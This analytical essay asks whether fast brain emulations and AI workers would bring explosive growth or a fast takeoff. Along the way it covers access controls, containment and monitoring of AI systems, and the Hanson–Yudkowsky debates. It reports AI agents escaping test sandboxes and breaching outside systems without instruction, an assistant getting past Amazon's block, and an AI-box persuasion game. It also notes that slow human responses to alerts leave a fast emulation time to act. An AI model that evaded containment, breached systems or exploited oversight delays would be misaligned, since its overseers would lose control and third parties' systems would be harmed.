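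Suppose a biologist wants the best temperature, nutrient and dose for growing some cells, with ten choices for each, and every test takes ten days. Finding the best temperature, then the best nutrient at that temperature, then the best dose takes 30 cultures and 30 days. Testing every combination at once takes 1,000 cultures but only ten days, and it might find a combination that the step-by-step search would miss. With six things to vary instead of three, testing every combination would take a million cultures. Careful thought could rule out most of them in advance, and the emulation could do that thinking quickly.

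MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much the same of AI researchers. They accept that research would be held back by drug trials, a shortage of equipment and experiments that must be done one after another. But if experiments were scarce and thought was plentiful, they think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and analysing the best experiments. Laboratories could first hire more people, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and bring in robots later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as materials science.

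This is reasonable for fields with good theories and plenty of data. It is less convincing for ageing, Kelly's example of a problem where the necessary data don't exist yet.

### From hired workers to robot factories

The same order, with people first and robots later, appears in a larger argument about the whole economy. *The industrial explosion*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, predicts three stages:

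1. **People directed by AI.** AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
2. **Robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, which could double in number about once a year.
3. **Very small machines.** Tiny machines eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The argument depends on a feedback that today's economy lacks, in which factories produce the workers for more factories. A company that builds a second factory has to find people to work in it, and the supply of people grows slowly. Binder points out that this is one reason we consume about four-fifths of what we produce and spend most of the rest replacing things that wear out. If factories could produce their own workers, owners would have good reason to put far more of their output into new factories.

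Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the industries as a whole could grow if they reinvested everything and made their own robots and chips. With the production methods of 2017, they would double in size about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to less than two years. If half of the output went to people instead of new machines, output would double every 20 months.

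MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler example, with slower growth. If a set of automated factories could build an equal set in two years, and used three-quarters of its capacity to do so, the number of factories would grow 1.75-fold every two years and double about every two and a half. They think doubling times of months are also possible. They mention fruit flies, which can double their total weight in less than a week, as a hint that machines might one day do better still. But flies can reproduce themselves, and nobody has built a factory that can.

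The start would be slower than any of these figures suggest, because few automated factories exist. Binder calculates that if human-level AI arrived today, the economy's total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machine tools and builders, and more people might work in factories than before.

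Forethought's tenfold increase in the first stage seems high. By Barnett's formula, extra remote labour alone could produce it only if the elasticity of substitution between remote and on-site work were about 1 or higher. Otherwise it would take new tools that made each worker much more productive, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to supply. The shops in San Francisco and Stockholm show no sign of such gains yet, though a human-level AI would presumably make fewer purchasing mistakes.

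The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe could hold back this growth too. Binder answers that automation would free people to do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This is Amdahl's law with p equal to 0.95. But reaching that limit would require nearly the whole workforce to retrain for the same few jobs, some of which might take years to learn.

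Binder also makes a good case that minerals would not run out soon, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and even large increases in its cost would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels might take closer to two years to double. He expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. This may be true over decades, but permits matter a good deal over a few years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse leave them out of the construction times in their example.

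Unlike more sceptical economists, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Their conclusion applies once machines can make more machines without human labour, so it leaves open how long people would be needed before then.

Emulations could contribute to the first stage only if they became much cheaper. Suppose one emulation directed 1,000 workers, each paid $30 an hour for work worth the same amount. Their wages would total $30,000 an hour and the emulation's computers would cost $40,000 an hour, so it would have to more than double the workers' output to cover its own cost. If the computers cost a thousandth as much, an emulation directing ten workers would cover its cost by making them about 13 per cent more productive.

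## Access controls: accounts, identity checks, payments and permissions

An internet connection would let an emulation reach a bank's website, but the bank would not have to give it an account. A remote worker needs many permissions like this, and an emulation could probably get most of them only through a human sponsor, a person or company that opens accounts for it and takes responsibility for what it does. Even with a sponsor, some checks would slow it to near human speed. AI agents already face many of the same checks, and a few have broken through technical ones, but breaking in can't get an emulation a professional licence or a valid signature.

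### The checks a remote worker meets

The table lists the main checks in roughly the order that an emulated accountant looking for work would meet them.

| Check | Who sets it | Likely effect on an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Whoever runs its computers | Can block it completely |
| Login | Websites | Needs a sponsor's account |
| Test for being human | Websites | Slows it for a few seconds |
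| Request limit | Websites | Can hold it near human speed |
| Identity check | Banks and employers | Blocks it unless a sponsor steps in |
| Professional licence | Governments and professional bodies | Needs a licensed person to sign |
| Legal capacity to sign and own | The law | Needs a sponsor, unless the law changes |

The emulation's operator could connect it to the whole internet, to a short list of approved sites or to nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that operators would be strict. In the online supplement *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they argue that a completely isolated AI is safe but useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also lets it do harm. For example, an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, can still act in the world through her if she carries out plans she doesn't understand.

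Their argument concerns machines much cleverer than Alice. She could follow an emulated accountant's work, but like the people reviewing a fast programmer's code, she might not have time to read it all. Yudkowsky once played a boxed AI in a private chat and persuaded the person playing its guard to let him out. Yudkowsky is human, so the result applies to an emulation at least as well as to an AI, but the guard stood to lose only $20.

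Logins are a smaller obstacle. An emulation would remember its original's passwords. Many websites would send a confirmation code to the original's phone, but a sponsor could pass on the code or open a new account. An emulation could also solve the picture puzzles that test for humans, since it could recognize a traffic light as well as anyone. Many websites also monitor visitors' behavior, and a form filled in within a fiftieth of a second looks automatic. The emulation might have to spend ten seconds on the form, which at 1,000 times human speed would feel like nearly three hours.

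Request limits matter more, because they apply all day. If a website allows L requests an hour and a job needs r requests per hour of work, the emulation can do that job at most L/r times as fast as a person. GitHub's standard limit for a logged-in user's programs is 5,000 requests an hour, so an emulated programmer who needed one request per subjective minute could work up to 83 times as fast as a person. Email limits are much stricter. A personal Gmail account can send about 500 messages a day. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a person, and spending five subjective minutes on each message, would reach that limit in two and a half minutes of clock time and then have to wait until the next day. Its daily total would be only 1.7 times that of a person who wrote email around the clock. Business accounts have higher limits, and the emulation could spend longer on each message,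 but neither would bring it close to a thousand times a person's output.

### Identity, licences and signatures

American banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. American employers must examine a new employee's identity documents within three business days of the employee starting work. These checks were designed for applicants who have a body and a legal existence. If scanning destroyed the original brain, the authorities would presumably record the person as dead and the bank would close the person's accounts, even though the emulation had the person's memories.

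A company could avoid the employment check by hiring the emulation as a service, much as it buys accounting software, which requires no such check. The emulation would then start work sooner, but the company selling the service would sign the contract and collect the fee.

Licences are harder to avoid. In the United States, a certified public accountant must pass exams and typically work for at least a year, with another licensed accountant confirming the experience. An emulation might have all the original person's knowledge but no licence. It could prepare a client's accounts for a licensed person to review and sign, as junior staff do now. Suppose a person takes 40 hours to prepare the accounts and the reviewer takes two. Even if the emulation prepared them instantly, the job would take two hours instead of 42, which is 21 times faster, and one reviewer could sign only four sets in an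 eight-hour day.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can bind the person or company using it to a contract, even if no person reviewed what the software did. An emulation could therefore negotiate and agree to terms at full speed for a sponsor, but it could not own the proceeds unless the law recognized it as a person.

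The law might do so, as Sotala suggested, but some legislatures have moved the other way for AI. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A court would have to decide whether an emulated human counts as AI. If the law treated an emulation as the same person as its original, and the owner then made a hundred copies, each might be able to sell the same house. Lawmakers would probably want to settle this before letting any copy sign legal documents.

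### How websites treat AI agents

In 2026, some websites admit AI agents and others block them. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three causes of blocking: security rules, software that mistakes agents for scrapers (programs that copy a site's contents in bulk), and deliberate decisions by companies. A fast emulation could easily be blocked for the second reason. An emulated accountant who opened every page of a supplier's catalogue in a few seconds would look like a scraper, even if she was reading each one.

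The best-known dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past it. Amazon also added OpenAI's crawlers to robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that this file is not legally binding, so a crawler can ignore it.

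Amazon then went to court, and in March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems. The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

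On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. It reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The user's browser loads each page, the assistant sends a picture of it to Perplexity, and Perplexity sends back instructions. The court therefore held that the user "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant's help. It added that the law is about access by a person, and that a tool is not a person, however advanced. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the ruling too broadly, because the court ruled only on the hacking laws and left open claims based on contracts and other kinds of harm.

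The ruling would help an emulation that worked as somebody's assistant, but perhaps not one that worked for itself. A passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes Perplexity's assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user's directions. An emulation would have its own plans. If a court treated it as a person, it would be the one accessing the website and might need the website's permission. It would also differ from Comet if it ran in a data centre and connected to Amazon directly.

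The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon had also just begun to block Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

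Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, concern security, privacy and transparency, and include a complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta says that Muse can't see its users' passwords. Amazon also has a commercial reason, since retailers like it want human shoppers whose attention they can sell to advertisers (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Shopify, which provides software for online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026). An emulation could look at the adverts, but it would have little use for physical goods such as shoes.

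Other companies have tried to make agents identify themselves. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, supports a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so the website can check who runs the agent. An operator could sign an emulation's requests in the same way. The signature would distinguish the emulation from an anonymous scraper, but the website could still block it.

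These disputes suggest that a technical block alone may not stop a determined company for long. A block backed by a contract is stronger, because the website can close the account of a customer who breaks the contract. An emulation's sponsor would have to weigh the work the emulation could do on Amazon against the risk of losing the account.

### Paying for things

Payment companies have started building systems for agents that let customers choose how much speed to give up for control. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's permission in a signed "mandate". When the customer is present, the agent has to wait for them to approve the exact basket of goods. A customer who expects to be away can sign instructions beforehand, such as what to buy and the most to pay, and the agent can then buy as soon as it finds a match. Visa and Mastercard also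 announced payment systems for agents in 2025.

All of these require a customer who already has a bank account or card. Cryptocurrency doesn't, because anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets a program pay for a web service in digital currency without opening an account. An emulation could use this to rent computers or buy data at its own speed. To turn its earnings into dollars, it would usually have to use an exchange that checks identities, so it would need a sponsor again.

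Banks can also delay a payment so that a person can review it. Since 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud.

### Proving that someone is a person

As AI gets better at passing for human, websites may ask for firmer proof that a user is a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed that trusted institutions, such as governments, issue each person at most one digital credential. A holder could use it to prove to a website that a real person was behind an account, without revealing who. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so nobody could link the holder's activity across websites. The scheme relied on AI being unable, as of 2024, to turn up somewhere in person or break modern cryptography.

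An emulation would fail an identity check that required a physical body, although its friends might consider it a person. If the original person had obtained a credential before the scan, the emulation might be able to keep using it until the issuer next asked to see the holder. A hundred copies of the emulation would have to share that credential and, on a website that allowed one account per person, that account's limits. If the account could send 500 emails a day, each copy could send an average of five.

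*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) suggests credentials that link an agent to the person it acts for and list what that person has allowed it to do. An emulation acting for a living person could use such a credential without anyone having to decide whether the emulation was itself a person.

Credentials for people have advanced more slowly. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give each person one digital identity. Authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning in 2024 because of privacy concerns, but it opened in the United States in 2025. Adler and colleagues did not think a credential had to use biometric data, and a government that already issues passports could issue one without it.

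### Whether controls hold against capable software

AI agents broke through serious technical controls several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

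An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

The most careful measurement comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its staff reviewed the network's security and planted no way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the first model to complete an easier test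 network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave it extra access at the start. An earlier report from the AI Security Institute also noted that its test networks had no penalties for setting off alarms. A model that sets off many alarms would do worse against a company that responds to them. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

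These results apply to AI models with exceptional hacking skills. An emulated accountant would be no better at breaking into a network than the original accountant. An emulated security expert might do well but would be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Running an emulation for that long on today's chips would cost over $200,000 and, at five times human speed, would give it about 26 hours of working time.

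Breaking into systems would also do little for an emulation's ordinary work. It might gain data or computing power, but a client who wants audited accounts needs a signature from someone with a genuine licence. If the client discovered that the auditor's licence was forged, someone would have to redo the work. Breaking in would be more useful to an emulation that wanted to steal, since a thief doesn't need anyone to accept the result.

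### How OpenAI now contains its models

OpenAI has responded by isolating its models more thoroughly during training. According to SecurityWeek, it rearranged its network so that one compromised job can't by itself provide internet access. A research model still gained limited internet access in September 2026, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, in what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "an offline world". It uses its strongest models to look for ways out. They found some, including new paths to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order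 a halt, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds.

This protection suits a model in training better than an emulation at work. An emulated lawyer cut off from the internet could still draft from a stored library but couldn't write to a client. Its operator would more likely allow it a short list of websites and monitor its use of them. That is riskier than complete isolation, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give.

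### Speed on both sides

Working fast makes an emulation easy to notice. No human employee opens 400 customer files in a minute, and a simple program can lock any account that does. The program would also lock out honest emulations, which might then have to wait a day for the company's support desk to unlock the account.

People are slow to respond to alarms. If a guard takes half an hour to read an alert, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has about three subjective weeks. OpenAI's 35 seconds would give it nearly ten hours. At five times human speed, perhaps the most that today's chips allow, 35 seconds would give it less than three minutes.

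How quickly a halt takes effect may matter less than how quickly someone orders it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A guard who noticed it in the first hour and could halt the model within 35 seconds would have stopped it with over four hours left. The government didn't learn of the Medicare breach for three months. Automatic halts remove the wait for a decision, but they also interrupt honest work when the monitoring raises a false alarm.

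An operator can change how fast an emulation thinks, a control no employer has over a person. The operator could run it at 1,000 times human speed while it studied a contract, then at human speed while it moved money, so that a supervisor could follow each step. If moving money took up a tenth of the job, Amdahl's law would limit the whole job to ten times human speed.

Approving routine actions in advance would save time. Suppose an emulated buyer makes 200 purchases an hour and a manager takes three minutes to approve each one. The company would need ten managers. If it allowed all purchases under $500 without approval, and these made up 95 per cent of the total, one manager could approve the other ten purchases in half an hour. The emulation could then waste up to $95,000 an hour on small purchases, so the company would probably limit the emulation's total spending too.

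## Whether fast digital workers would bring a fast takeoff

Fast digital workers would probably speed up technology a great deal, but over months or years rather than days. The most dramatic predictions are about workers who design computers. If emulated engineers design a faster chip and then run on it, they will finish the next chip sooner. In theory, this feedback can send progress towards infinity within a few years. In practice, factories and experiments take time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI systems did a fast-growing share of AI research in 2026, but the companies that make them give different accounts of how much this has sped up progress.

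### Bostrom's three takeoff speeds

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the change from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability. *Superintelligence 6*, a later part of the reading-group guide to his book, lists three kinds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments could pass laws and sign treaties during a slow takeoff, but a fast one might end before most people heard about it.

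A fast takeoff would need more than fast thinking. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation experiences about 2.7 subjective years in a day, which is less time than most people need for a doctorate. At five times human speed, it experiences only five days. Millions of copies could do far more in the same day, but only on work that can be divided among them.

Bostrom describes progress with a simple equation:

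rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If ten times as many researchers work on a problem that has become ten times as hard, progress continues at the same rate.

Bostrom expects the effort put into improving machines to rise steeply once they reach human level. Investors would put in more money, and after a point he calls the crossover, the system would make most of the improvements to itself. He finds it harder to judge how difficult emulations would be to improve. Progress would probably get easier after the first human emulation, because engineers could then adjust software instead of scanning brains, and harder again once they had made the easy improvements. He concludes that a moderate or fast takeoff is likely but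 doesn't rule out a slow one.

Grace, who wrote the guide, was not convinced, because effort on many kinds of projects increases without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Grace gives the example of Google. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches and the company makes searching 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. The feedback is much stronger for an emulated engineer who improves emulation software, because a program that runs 10 per cent faster speeds up all of the engineer's thinking.

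### Faster computers designed by faster minds

Yudkowsky put the argument for an explosion in its simplest form in November 1996. Hanson had suggested on a mailing list that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky answered, in an email headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, that the researchers would only have to run on the computers they were improving and would not have to get smarter.

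Computing speed was then doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that each doubling really took two years of research, so that researchers who thought twice as fast would need only one year of clock time. Starting from human speed, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds four years. In *The Singularity* (2010), an analysis of these arguments, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Physical limits would stop computers from becoming infinitely fast, but he thinks they could still become far faster than humans.

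Sotala notes that a speed explosion would continue only until it met a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. Suppose that factory work takes half a year of each two-year cycle. Faster-thinking engineers could shorten only the other year and a half.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time if the whole cycle is research | Time if half a year is factory time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
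| 2nd | 4 | 1 year | 1.25 years |
| 3rd | 8 | 0.5 years | 0.875 years |
| 4th | 16 | 0.25 years | 0.69 years |
| 5th | 32 | 0.125 years | 0.59 years |
| 10th | 1,024 | a day and a half | 0.503 years |
| **All ten** | | **4 years** | **8 years** |

With the factory included, the cycles level off at half a year. Growth is then exponential, with speed doubling every six months indefinitely, four times as often as at the original pace. This is Amdahl's law again, with p equal to 0.75. Computers would still become 1,000 times faster in 8 years instead of 20, but their speed would never become infinite, and no cycle would require designing, building and testing a chip in a day and a half.

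The fixed part may be longer than half a year. A modern chip spends about three months in the factory, but a new generation of chips often needs new machines, and a new factory takes years to build. If the fixed part were a year and a half of a two-year cycle, the cycles would shrink only to a year and a half, and progress would end up a third faster.

A smaller gain from each cycle would matter less than a fixed delay. An emulation's speed may depend on the links between chips, whose capacity has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. If each cycle were all research, successive cycles would take 2 years, 1.43 years, 1.02 years and so on, for a total of seven years instead of the four it would take if speed doubled each cycle.

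Rising difficulty could also prevent the explosion. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, the engineers would need two, four and then eight subjective years. They would also think twice as fast each time, so every doubling would take two years of clock time, as before. If the research tripled each time, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress would slow. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the difficulty stays the same, although he wrote that it worked however the difficulty scaled.

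### Running the whole economy on its own chips

Yudkowsky later gave a more careful version in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Let y be the total subjective time that the researchers have lived through, and s the speed of their computers. If speed grows exponentially with research, then s = e^y in suitable units. The researchers run on the same computers, so s is also the rate at which they live through subjective time:

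dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it reaches infinity at time C. With a doubling every two subjective years, that happens after about 2.9 years. This is sooner than in the 1996 series because the minds speed up continuously rather than at the end of each cycle.

Yudkowsky used the chip maker Intel to illustrate the difference between weak and strong feedback. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, they would need perhaps 17 months instead of 18 to double the number of transistors on a chip, because slow computers were not what held them back. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on old computers, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use more of the old ones. If the engineers were emulations, however, chips from six doublings ahead would speed up everything they did 64-fold.

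Engineers running at 1,000 times human speed could go ten subjective years without a new idea and lose less than four days of clock time. But Yudkowsky got this result by assuming that the whole economy, including customers and investors, ran on the chips, and that it had robots with hands and sensors that kept getting faster too. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said that if hands and sensors were the limit, their speed should go into the equation instead. Hanson complained in the comments that the model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models.

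### One project or the whole economy

This exchange was part of a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 book, collects their posts ("foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the economy, as companies traded with each other and copied each other's advances.

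Hanson also expected fast change. Under his growth models, an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would get ahead than about whether life would change quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson reasoned from earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky objected that numbers of people or tonnes of grain are a poor measure of how quickly a process finds better designs. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his theory to the historical record, he needed other data to connect it to. This was a fair demand, but Hanson's data could not settle the matter either, because history contains no example of workers who ran on their own products.

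Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He adds that contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

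Carl Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a single emulation project could bring a fast takeoff. A successful project would employ perhaps a few thousand scientists and engineers. Once an emulation cost less to run than a skilled person's wages, the project could copy its own best engineers instead of hiring more. The supply of computers, rather than of experts, would then limit its progress, and each improvement to the software would let the same computers run more copies.

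Shulman wrote this as an equation. If s is the total research done so far, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, then

ds/dt = h × e

where e depends on s. Growth is steady only if e rises exactly in proportion to s. If e rises faster than s, research explodes, and if it rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman thought that a government could tip the balance by giving the project much of a country's computing power, enough for millions of copies. But if e is a simple power of s, ten times the hardware only makes the same history happen ten times faster. A process that was going to slow down still does.

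Hanson expected emulation software to become several orders of magnitude more efficient through improvements that would be easy at first but soon become hard. He also thought it would take months or years for regulators to approve a project and customers to accept it. Shulman answered that emulations could earn money sooner by selling music, books and games online under an existing company's name. That would avoid many of the checks an emulated accountant would face, although the business would still have to find an audience.

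Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, offer more recent support for Hanson's view that the whole economy could accelerate. After reviewing a dozen arguments, they see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30 per cent a year by 2100. In one of their models, growth passes 30 per cent if the economy saves a fifth of its income and a digital worker costs less than about $15,000 to build. They think AI could cost that little if its software became as efficient as the brain.

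Emulations on today's hardware would be far too expensive. If each of an emulation's 20,000 chips cost $25,000, the machine would cost $500 million. Running at five times human speed, with time off for rest, it would do the work of about ten full-time people, so the hardware would cost $50 million per full-time worker replaced. That is more than 3,000 times the limit in the model.

### Copies that work as one team

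Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives another reason why one group might pull ahead. A "superorganism" here is a group of related emulations, each willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could start every short job with a freshly rested copy, which is the remedy for tiredness that Sotala borrowed from Shulman. Shulman estimates that this could make emulations several times as productive at jobs lasting less than an hour.

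The larger gains would build up over time. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies in different ways, test them, delete all but the best, and repeat the process with copies of those. It could test simulated drugs or surgery in the same way, even though most attempts would leave the copies worse off. Its members would also be trustworthy, because the group could test a saved copy's loyalties thoroughly and then reuse it many times.

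Shulman thinks a country that allowed this could gain overwhelming economic and military power. Fast growth makes that more plausible, because it would turn a short lead into a large one. A six-month lead makes an economy growing by 3 per cent a year about 1.5 per cent larger than its rival, but it would make one that doubled every four weeks about 90 times its rival's size. The rival would have a strong reason to copy the leader, and Shulman accepts that other countries might abandon their own restrictions.

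In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that sharing values is less useful and has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Copies that specialize in different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to the same saved copy would therefore innovate less. Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

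Hanson is more persuasive about large groups than small ones. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate more easily, and a few thousand of them could make a very good research team. But that doesn't mean the team would grow to the size of a country. Neither writer had data, and many people would refuse to be copied on either set of terms.

### Why faster is different from smarter

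Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. If both happened, and every two subjective years of work made minds twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, there would in theory be infinitely many generations within four years.

Emulation alone leads only to the first. Chalmers calls a way of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. A programmer can usually improve a program, but once an emulation copies a brain accurately, copying it more accurately doesn't make it smarter. Chalmers thinks emulations could still help by working fast, by working in large groups, or by teaching researchers how brains work. Researchers might also alter an emulation to make it more intelligent, but it would no longer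 be a straightforward copy.

Yudkowsky regards extra speed as a poor substitute for a better mind, because a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a person can do in one. This limitation matters less for ordinary work, since the original person could already do the job. It matters a good deal for a takeoff, which by definition ends with something far more capable than a person.

Diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion. If the first generation gains 10 per cent in intelligence, the next 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but argues that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

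Chalmers warns that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can disappear on another. In computer chess, for example, a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, shows that programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line over more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. This looks like diminishing returns, partly because of the rating scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent also improved exponentially. A claim about takeoff therefore needs a scale that people care about, such as how long a job takes.

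### Better software on the same computers

Many recent writers think a fast takeoff would begin with software, because engineers can install a better algorithm the day they finish it, without building a factory. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling about threefold every year.

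Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has studied whether AI that automates this research could set off an explosion without new chips. As in Shulman's equation, the answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The table shows the consequences if the improved software does all the research and the hardware stays the same.

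| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.4 times as long |
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 2 | 29% shorter |

For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that doubling research effort raises productivity by a factor of only 2^0.32, or 1.25. For AI software, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 study by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a central estimate of about 1.2 for the same exponent, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values that would lead to an intelligence explosion and values at which progress would fizzle out.

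Even an explosion might be fairly gradual. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take a little over three years, compared with five years if each took six months. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Either would normally be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

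Critics, including Erdil and Barnett, argue that software research also has a slow physical step, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. An AI that has a thousand ideas in an hour still needs chips to try them on, and having more ideas doesn't make the supply of chips grow faster. How much this limits progress depends on how well researchers' work can replace computing power, which is another elasticity of substitution. The table assumes that the two start with equal weight, that the number of researchers grows without limit, and that computing power stays fixed.

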